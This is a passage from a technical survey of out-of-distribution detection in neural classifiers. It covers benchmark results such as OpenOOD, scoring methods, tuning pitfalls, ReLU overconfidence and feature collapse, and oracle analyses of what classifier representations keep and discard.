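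Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, models this feedback with a single number, the share $\rho$ of wrong entries in the memory. In the experiments, the expected share of wrong entries among new additions was close to a straight line, $a + b\rho$. With $b$ below 1, the memory settles where additions are as impure as the memory itself:

$$\rho = a + b\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

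or at 1 if this formula gives more than 1. The measured values, about 0.05 for $a$ and 0.945 for $b$, put $\rho$ at roughly 0.9. Balachandran attributes the high $b$ to the rule of adding a fixed share of every batch, and not to any particular network.

The experiments covered 96 combinations of network and data, including photographs, text and documents. When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, more than 90% of the inputs stored in the OOD memory were ID. Updating lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. When 1% of inputs were OOD, the updates did harm in all 96 combinations. OOD inputs are usually rare in a monitoring system, and updating is dangerous when they are rare because most batches contain nothing that belongs in the memory.

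Balachandran's remedy is to judge each addition against a fixed reserve of held-out ID samples instead of the memory. Wrong entries then can't make further wrong entries more likely, and they stayed at or below about 11% of the memory in the main experiments. The remedy prevents harm but doesn't improve AUROC, because it still ranks inputs with the original score. Adding thousands of genuine ID samples to a memory of ID examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005, so there was little to gain from updating.

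Detectors calibrated once on training data and never updated flagged 19.4% of ID inputs, against a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, because the features of ID inputs varied differently at test time. Balachandran also proposes setting the threshold from the unlabelled stream, with a correction for the estimated share of OOD inputs. Where the shift was substantial and at most 10% of inputs were OOD, this reduced false alarms to 4.2% on average. The corrected threshold typically caught about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as one set with labelled data.

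No method without labels can avoid such a loss in every case. Suppose a stream contains 950 ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs, and the OOD scores have the same distribution as the most novel tenth of ID scores. That range contains 95 ID inputs and all 50 OOD inputs, or 145 inputs. Another stream has the same 1,000 scores, but all its inputs are ID and their distribution has drifted. To keep false alarms at 10% in the drifted stream, a detector may flag only 100 inputs. It must do the same in the first stream, because the scores are identical, so it catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. With labels, it could tell the two streams apart and flag all 145 inputs in the first, catching every OOD input while still raising false alarms on only 10% of the ID inputs.

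## Benchmark tests of detection scores

Researchers can use held-out ID samples to limit a detector's false alarms, but they have to test how many OOD inputs it catches within that limit. They do this with benchmarks, which take familiar inputs from one data set and new inputs from others.

### A trial step by step

OpenOOD v1.5, from Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 detection methods, and later studies have built on it. Its CIFAR-10 trial has five steps:

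1. Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 network to classify CIFAR-10's training images.
2. They reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning, together with 1,000 photographs from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. Those 20 categories do not appear in the final test.
3. They compute a detection score for each of the other 9,000 test images and for each image in six OOD collections. Two are near-OOD (CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet) and four are far-OOD (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes).
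4. For each OOD collection, they compute AUROC and FPR@95. If ID counts as the positive class, the threshold for FPR@95 is the one that 8,550 of the 9,000 ID images pass.
5. They average the results within the near and far groups, and repeat the procedure with two more networks trained from scratch.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by image quality or format. Some earlier tests used out-of-distribution images with obvious artefacts, which made detection trivial.

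The ImageNet test is similar but uses a pretrained ResNet-50 for most methods. Its near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard (49,000 images in 980 categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). Its far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (assorted photographs).

### Four scores

A classifier's last layer converts the features $h$ of an input into one number per class, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Some scores use only the logits:

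$$\text{maximum softmax probability} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{energy} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low maximum probability or a high energy suggests that an input is OOD. The following logits for a three-class network show how the two scores can disagree.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp (minus the energy) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4.07 |
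| (10, 7, 6) | 0.936 | 10.07 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 4.70 |

Adding 6 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the probability. The first two inputs therefore have the same maximum probability, although the second produced a much stronger response. The third input fits two classes equally well, so it is the most novel of the three by maximum probability. The first is the most novel by energy.

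Other scores use the features:

$$\text{Mahalanobis} = \min_c \,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c), \qquad \text{nearest neighbour} = \| h - h_{(k)} \|$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes, and $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis score (strictly a squared distance) gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 10 from the class average adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second. With $k = 1$, thresholding the nearest-neighbour distance accepts the balls around training samples described earlier, but in feature space.

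### What OpenOOD found

The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC for selected methods. ASH removes most of the activity in a late layer before computing a score from the logits. RotPred trains the network to also predict how far an image has been rotated, and uses that prediction in its score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
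| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| RotPred | 0.927 / 0.966 | 0.764 / 0.884 | 0.765 / 0.900 |

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet's far-OOD images, it improves on maximum softmax probability, a baseline from 2017, by more than 0.1. On near-OOD images the gain is only 0.02, and ASH still ranks the OOD image as more familiar in 22% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers mostly worked with far-OOD data. Near-OOD images aren't always harder to detect, though, and on CIFAR-100 both output-based scores do slightly better on them than on far-OOD images.

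The best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.822, comes from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on distorted mixtures of its images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results for VRA and PLF, two newer methods that reshape a network's features. On ImageNet, neither beats plain ASH in either group.

All these figures come from tests whose ID images closely resemble the training images. In *full-spectrum* trials, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes to the ID images. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet then falls by more than 0.1 for most methods, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for maximum softmax probability. The detectors evidently respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes, so a user who wants to accept blurry images of dogs can expect considerably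 worse results than those in the standard table.

### Familiar objects in the OOD set

An OOD collection may contain images of objects from the training classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection. The images in NINCO were checked by hand.

The effect of missing such images is easy to estimate. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really ID and score like other ID images, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

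$$(1-c)A + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 20% of the images labelled OOD are actually ID, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.9. Its FPR@95 is 19%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of those mislabelled as OOD. A worse detector that happens to reject unusual ID images could score higher.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a near-OOD benchmark had placed a class from the training set in its OOD set. Correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Mislabelling ordinary ID images as OOD can pull a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so the detector presumably scored the misplaced class as even more familiar than the average ID image.

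### Choosing the settings

Many methods have settings, and the natural way to choose them is to test them on some OOD images. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, warned early on that this can make a detector look far better than it is. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate one data set from another. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two data sets, but when they replaced the outliers with a third data set, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

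To remedy this, they used one data set to define the familiar inputs, a second to set the detector's threshold and other parameters, and a third to measure its accuracy. They ran 308 such experiments for each method. ODIN, a modified version of maximum softmax probability, did best overall on the larger and more varied image sets, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. A nearest-neighbour method that compared raw pixels beat maximum softmax probability on average, mainly because it did well on small, simple images. On more complex images, its accuracy was close to chance.

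AUROC doesn't test the choice of threshold. A score can have a perfect AUROC on each of two OOD collections yet need a different threshold for each. Shafaei and colleagues fixed each method's threshold before testing it on the final outliers, as anyone running a real system would have to do.

Later papers often ignored the warning. Zhang and colleagues say that tuning or training detectors on the same OOD data used to test them is pervasive. Even in the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training and test images shared categories. Version 1.5 keeps those categories separate, but it still uses OOD images selected by its designers for tuning.

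Mondal and colleagues tuned the same detectors on different OOD collections and found that FPR@95 varied enough to change which detector ranked first. They also tuned PLF on random noise and applied it to a CIFAR-100 classifier. PLF's AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.518, barely better than guessing.

Their alternative uses only the training set. They leave out some of its classes, retrain the classifier on the rest, and choose the settings that best detect the missing classes, averaged over many random selections. Tuned this way, PLF reached 0.787 on the same digits. The results are mixed when compared with tuning on the images OpenOOD chose. For ASH on CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC rises from 0.753 to 0.780, but for PLF on ImageNet, far-OOD AUROC falls from 0.953 to 0.919. Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable, which seems fair for detectors with one setting but a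 little generous for PLF, which has seven. The method also assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble a missing class from the same dataset.

### Why the rankings change

A detector's rank also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s with different training recipes, using eight OOD collections. Among classifiers with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, detection tended to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08.

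Krumpl and colleagues describe detection as improving and then worsening as classifier accuracy rises. On average, the decline is so slight that it is safer to say extra accuracy stops helping. But the decline is pronounced for some detectors, including ReAct, which clips unusually large features. Some of the most accurate classifiers were trained on blends of two images, using methods called MixUp and CutMix. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. A detector that works well may therefore get worse after an update that improves the classifier.

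Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in these changes. They trained several kinds of network on four small-image data sets and grouped the OOD collections as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data, measured with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet), scores based on the margin between classes worked best for near-OOD inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs got farther from the training data. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions of variation.

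How tightly each class's features cluster helps predict which detectors will do well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight such measurements to shortlist detectors for a new network without any OOD data for it. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%. That figure overstates the practical benefit because it is based on the best detector in the shortlist, and a user would still have to pick one. Their rankings use measures that penalise accepting misclassified ID inputs as well as accepting OOD inputs, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's AUROCs.

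The same study offers an explanation for the poor Mahalanobis results on ImageNet. Later work found that rescaling the features before computing the score fixes much of the problem, so the score's poor results in OpenOOD are partly due to unscaled features.

### Confident answers and uncertain answers

Li and colleagues think that better tuning and matching will not solve the main problem. A classifier's outputs measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and an input can be OOD without causing that uncertainty. The researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

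To see how common this is, they tested 14 networks on ImageNet against three OOD collections. One of these, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs from the larger collection behind ImageNet, limited to categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's thousand classes. Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of OOD images. Energy, the maximum logit and the entropy of the probabilities all averaged above 60%. On photographs of stripes, one category in Textures, every output-based score performed about as badly as guessing.

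Familiar inputs can also produce uncertain answers. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so it is reasonable for a classifier to divide its probability between, say, a desk and a lamp. When Li and colleagues compared only these multi-label photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to about 0.6. Energy did not flag the ambiguous logits (4, 4, 0) as novel in the example above, but the output-based scores generally failed on these photographs. The test uses only the hardest ID images, so 0.6 is not an estimate of overall performance, but the result shows that many false alarms occur on ordinary scenes with several objects.

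They found an even worse result for text. BART, a language model, had been trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the OOD data were pairs of sentences from image captions, every output-based score had an FPR@95 of at least 95%, no better than the 95% expected from a random score. The scores were therefore useless for detecting that the source had changed. This is less alarming than the result for dogs, because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, so a confident answer may well be right.

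### Disagreement between models

Some researchers respond that the relevant uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Its counterpart, *aleatoric* uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the data themselves. To estimate them, one can train several networks and compare their predictions $p$:

$$H(\mathbb{E}[p]) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

$H$ is *entropy*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the networks. The left side is the total uncertainty of their averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and $I$, the epistemic part, measures disagreement between the networks. If two networks both give a photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and 50% of being a dog, the total is 1 bit and $I$ is 0, so a detector based on $I$ would accept the photograph despite its ambiguity.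 If one network is certain of a cat and the other of a dog, the total is still 1 bit, but $I$ is also 1 bit, so the detector would reject the photograph.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though the number of OOD inputs in the world does not. They fitted a final layer on features from a trained ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the range of plausible weights. With more training data, that range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

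The experiment is convincing for a final layer on fixed features, where enough data determine the weights, but less so for networks trained in full. Yousefzadeh's polynomials agreed on all the training points but differed farther out, and separately trained networks might also keep disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs however much ID data they share. In practice, such disagreement has not been a dependable signal. Shafaei and colleagues tested groups of five networks, and single networks run seven times with random units switched off. Both methods did worse on average than a simple classifier trained on one network's logits. However, they used total uncertainty rather than disagreement alone, so ambiguous ID images also counted against them.

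### Training with examples of novelty

*Outlier exposure* shows the classifier some OOD images during training and rewards it for being uncertain about them. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{ID}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{outliers}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all $K$ classes, which is 10% each for CIFAR-10. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

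In OpenOOD, the training outliers for CIFAR come from 597 ImageNet categories that do not appear in the test. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure achieved a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, while no method without outliers in the main comparison exceeded 0.811. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was 0.814, below RotPred's 0.884. Zhang and colleagues explain that the outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD collections, but look little like the digits and textures in the far-OOD collections. They did not try the method on the full ImageNet, partly because it is hard to find outliers that overlap with neither its classes nor the test images.

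Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 version and also measured accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the same ten classes. Detection improved for most collections but not for handwritten digits. Accuracy on the altered images fell by more than 10%. A network trained to be unsure about a large range of unfamiliar images may also become unsure about altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurry photo of a cat. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (94.6%, against 95.1% without outliers), so a standard benchmark would not show most of the loss in accuracy.

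A more direct approach gives the classifier an extra class for everything unseen. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class, and tested it on CIFAR-100's other 96 categories. It classified bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had learned to recognise things like cups and skyscrapers rather than unseen things in general, much as Shafaei and colleagues' two-way classifier had learned only its particular outliers. Li and colleagues still consider an extra class the most natural fix if someone can collect examples that represent future unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt that anyone can do so in a setting such as driving.

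### The case for better classifiers

The failures of these scores are only partial. An average FPR@95 of 66.5% still means that the detector catches about a third of OOD inputs while rejecting 5% of ID inputs, whereas a random detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch 5%. Several scores reach an AUROC above 0.9 on far-OOD images with no retraining, and some add almost no computation to running the classifier.

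The scores also improve with the network. Li and colleagues' own measurements for maximum softmax probability show how much:

| FPR@95 | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pretrained on a vast image collection | 56% | 48% | 45% |

DINOv2 learns from images without labels, so its training is less likely to discard information that doesn't help with a fixed list of classes. Zhang and colleagues compared a smaller DINOv2 network with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, and DINOv2 did better in every detection test. CLIP did much better on far-OOD images, but there was no clear difference on near-OOD images.

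A network's supervision can also include human reaction times. In *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) recorded more than 200,000 of these on a matching task with ImageNet photographs. They then trained a network so that the same images were easy or hard for it as for people. Accuracy on images from unknown classes rose by 33%, and accuracy on known classes also improved. The people had worked only with known classes, so the gain did not come from training the network on examples from unknown classes.

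Higher accuracy seems to improve detection mostly when the classifier is poor to begin with. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between ImageNet accuracy and AUROC up to about 75% accuracy, above which results varied more. Krumpl and colleagues found that the relation changed at almost the same point in a single architecture. In OpenOOD, vision transformers with more than 81% accuracy detected OOD images no better overall than a ResNet-50 with 76%.

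Pretraining also makes the results harder to interpret. The best networks on ImageNet-OOD had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their AUROC was much higher than that of rivals with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but they had already trained on the "unseen" categories, which were missing only from the classifier's final list of labels. Such pretraining may be a good way for a user to detect more novelties, but the higher score is weak evidence of how the network would handle a category that was also missing from pretraining. Scale does not remove the underlying errors, since some OOD images remain indistinguishable from ID images even in the largest network's features.

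### Novelty outside the benchmark

*What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that evaluations usually fix both the ID and the OOD data before comparing methods. This makes the comparison fair, but the AUROC then depends on the chosen OOD data as well as the detector. In the sixteen-image example, the score based on pixel differences had an AUROC of 0.825 against all ten OOD images. It would have been 1 against only 0110, 1010 and 1100, and 0.75 against only the other seven.

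The same thing happens at full size. With Mondal and colleagues' tuning, the nearest-neighbour score for an ImageNet ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 0.631 on SSB-hard, 0.799 on NINCO, 0.860 on iNaturalist, 0.869 on OpenImage-O and 0.969 on Textures. A benchmark averages these numbers with equal weights, but no one knows how often each kind of input would occur in real use.

The reported margins of error don't cover this uncertainty. OpenOOD reports a near-OOD AUROC of 0.906, plus or minus 0.002, for the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10. That margin measures how much the result varies across Zhang and colleagues' training runs. Thousands of test images make the figure for each near-OOD collection precise, but there are only two such collections, both of small photographs of objects. Testing on another 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 would reveal almost nothing about how well the score detects X-rays,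 images from a broken sensor or objects that nobody has photographed yet.

Testing on a wider range of collections can expose more failures, as the stripes in Textures did. It can't establish a failure rate for novel inputs in general, because benchmark designers don't draw their collections at random from everything that might turn up. Deliberate attacks are even harder to represent with a fixed collection of images, because an attacker's choice of input depends on the detector. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can easily defeat existing detectors.

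## Experiments on what classifier representations keep and discard

A benchmark can show that a detector accepted a dog as a truck, but not where in the network the difference between them disappeared. A classifier with two input coordinates illustrates two ways such a difference can disappear. In all its training examples, the second coordinate is near 0. The first coordinate, $x_1$, is near −1 for class A and near 1 for class B, so it is enough to tell the classes apart. Suppose the network uses $x_1$ as its only feature and computes a logit of $2x_1$ for class B and $-2x_1$ for class A.

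| Input | Feature | Probability of class B | Distance to the nearest training feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 0.982 | about 0 |
| (5, 0), new | 5 | 0.999999998 | about 4 |
| (1, 50), new | 1 | 0.982 | about 0 |

The input (5, 0) has a feature far from those of the training data, in a region where no training example constrained the network's output. The network is more confident there than on familiar inputs, but a detector that measures distance between features would still flag it. The input (1, 50) is much farther from the training data, but it has the same feature as the familiar input (1, 0), so no score computed from that feature can flag it without also flagging (1, 0).

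### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the kind of overconfidence seen at (5, 0) occurs in nearly every network built from *ReLUs*, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

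Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region and stay there. In that last region, each class $l$ has a logit of $\alpha\, v_l \cdot x + a_l$. If $k$ is the class whose logit rises fastest, its probability is

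$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

Every exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability approaches 1. For example, if the logit of class $k$ starts 1 below that of the only other class and gains 0.5 on it for each unit of $\alpha$, the probability of class $k$ is 50% at $\alpha = 2$, 98.2% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 20$. If all logits are divided by a constant, a common way to reduce a classifier's confidence, $\alpha$ just has to be larger to reach the same probability.

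The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in the last region, which would be unlikely in a trained network. It doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. Networks trained on four image collections were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

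Other kinds of classifier avoid the problem. A *radial basis function* network adds up bumps centred on the training examples, much like the one-class support vector machine described earlier. Far from all the examples the bumps fade to nothing, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. All probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

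$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are and $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough.

For ReLU networks, they proposed training on noise as well as on real images. Their method looks in a small neighbourhood of each noise image for the version that makes the classifier most confident, and trains the classifier to be less confident there. Here are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10, with the classifier's confidence as the detection score:

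| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 0.852 |

Accuracy on familiar images didn't suffer. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The method made no difference in the last row, which matters most for recognising unfamiliar objects. Photographs of new objects are nothing like noise, and training a network to be less confident on noise evidently does not make it less confident on these photographs.

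In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced a network's single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and averaged the resulting predictions. Far from the data, each network still assigns nearly 100% confidence to one class, but that class may differ between networks. If 84% of the networks favour class B in some direction, the averaged confidence in class B approaches 84% instead of 100%. They proved that, with two classes, the averaged confidence approaches a limit below 100% that depends on how widely the weights vary.

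That limit can still be well above 50%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) aims to bring it down to 50% by adding a source of uncertainty that grows faster than the logits. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead combines the classifier with a second network that judges whether an input is ID, and proves that the combination becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data.

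None of these guarantees ensures that the features record what is new. The least compute-intensive form of the Bayesian method, which averages over only the last layer's weights, would treat (1, 50) exactly like (1, 0), because every version of the last layer receives the same feature for both inputs.

### Feature collapse

Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues call this loss of distinctions *feature collapse*. Li and colleagues demonstrated it clearly with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the class averages, had an AUROC of 0.537. Most dogs presumably share the traits that distinguish a cat from a truck, and the training task didn't require the network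 to learn anything more about cats.

One remedy is to train the network so that it approximately preserves distances. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an input $x$, the aim is that for every pair of inputs

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from producing a huge change in the features, and the lower limit prevents collapse. In the two-coordinate example $L_1$ is zero, because (1, 0) and (1, 50) have the same feature.

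Many image networks consist of *residual* layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most 0.9 times as much as the input does, the layer preserves at least a tenth of every distance between inputs. After ten such layers, the guaranteed fraction falls to one ten-billionth, although distances may typically shrink far less. The lower limit also can't hold for all possible images if the network has fewer features than inputs, because any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features gives some different images the same features. It might still hold among natural photographs, which vary in far fewer ways. But a network that preserves pixel distances also preserves differences in brightness and background, which a classifier should usually ignore.

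The blog post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* tries to use this compression to detect unfamiliar inputs. The method nudges an image slightly and measures how much a middle layer's output changes. According to the post, training devotes more of the representation to familiar inputs and "pinches" the rest, so a small change in output suggests an unfamiliar input. One reader objected that a network may respond more strongly in some familiar regions than in others. The method also can't separate (1, 0) from (1, 50) in the two-coordinate classifier, because the classifier's feature responds to a nudge in exactly the same way at both points.

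### Testing features with an oracle

A detector may fail because the features lack the necessary information or because its score doesn't use the information they contain. To find out which, researchers train an *oracle*, a classifier that learns from labelled features to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. An oracle is impractical as a detector because it needs examples of the kind of OOD input it is meant to detect. But if it does well where ordinary scores do badly, the features contain the necessary information and the scores fail to use it.

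In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained networks on six of CIFAR-10's classes, or 80 of CIFAR-100's, and treated the remaining classes as unknown. A second set of networks was trained on all the classes, to show how well the same architecture could do if it had seen the unknown ones. Some networks learned only to classify, while others also learned to reconstruct the image from their features. The ordinary score in this table is the *maximum logit*, the classifier's highest logit for any class.

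| AUROC | CIFAR-10, classify | CIFAR-10, classify and reconstruct | CIFAR-100, classify | CIFAR-100, classify and reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Oracle, features learned from known classes | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
| Oracle, features learned from all classes | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.809 | 0.845 |

In the first column, the oracle beats the maximum logit by 0.129 because it makes better use of the same features. Training the features on all the classes adds another 0.082. Scoring and features are therefore both problems, and scoring is the larger one here.

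Garrepalli points out that telling six classes apart takes only three bits, so a classifier could discard everything else about an image. The oracle's AUROC of 0.905 suggests that ordinary training discards far less than that. Requiring reconstruction preserves more information and raises the oracle's AUROC to 0.983, but the maximum logit's improves by only 0.011, which suggests that this score makes little use of the extra information.

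Li and colleagues ran a similar test on four networks trained on ImageNet, using a linear classifier as the oracle. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the *irreducible error*, meaning the error that no feature-based score could remove. This error shrank slowly as networks grew, and was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest DINOv2 model.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a linear oracle can miss information that another score could use. For example, if a feature is −1 or 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for new ones, a linear oracle does no better than guessing, but distance from the nearest familiar value separates them perfectly. This is less of a problem in large networks because they have many features. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible score, so the 5% is best read as an estimate.

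### Too many irrelevant features

Even when the features contain the information that distinguishes new inputs from familiar ones, a distance score may barely reflect it. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and new inputs differ from familiar ones only in the first, where their average is 3 higher. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.97 when computed from that feature alone, but only about 0.58 when computed from all 512. The difference in the first feature adds 9 to the average squared distance, but the other features give that distance a standard deviation of about 32 among familiar inputs.

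Li and colleagues measured this effect on the same four ImageNet networks. They found the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features taken together, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. On average, this raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

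The selection requires OOD data, though, and doesn't transfer. For one of the transformers, the directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Which features help apparently depends on the kind of novelty, so a designer who doesn't know what kind to expect can't tell which features to drop.

Combining features with logits doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The network computes its logits from the features, so the logits can't add information that the features lack.

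### The familiarity hypothesis

Distance scores do badly, but the maximum logit works to some extent despite its simplicity. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that it works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on birds may have features that respond to beaks and wings. A picture of a sofa activates few of them, so every logit stays low and the detector flags the picture without detecting any features specific to sofas.

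In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, familiar images activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or from the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and used images in which the outline of each object was already marked. By blurring only the object, they could find the features that depended on it. (Blurring leaves the outline intact, so this test may miss features that respond only to shape.)

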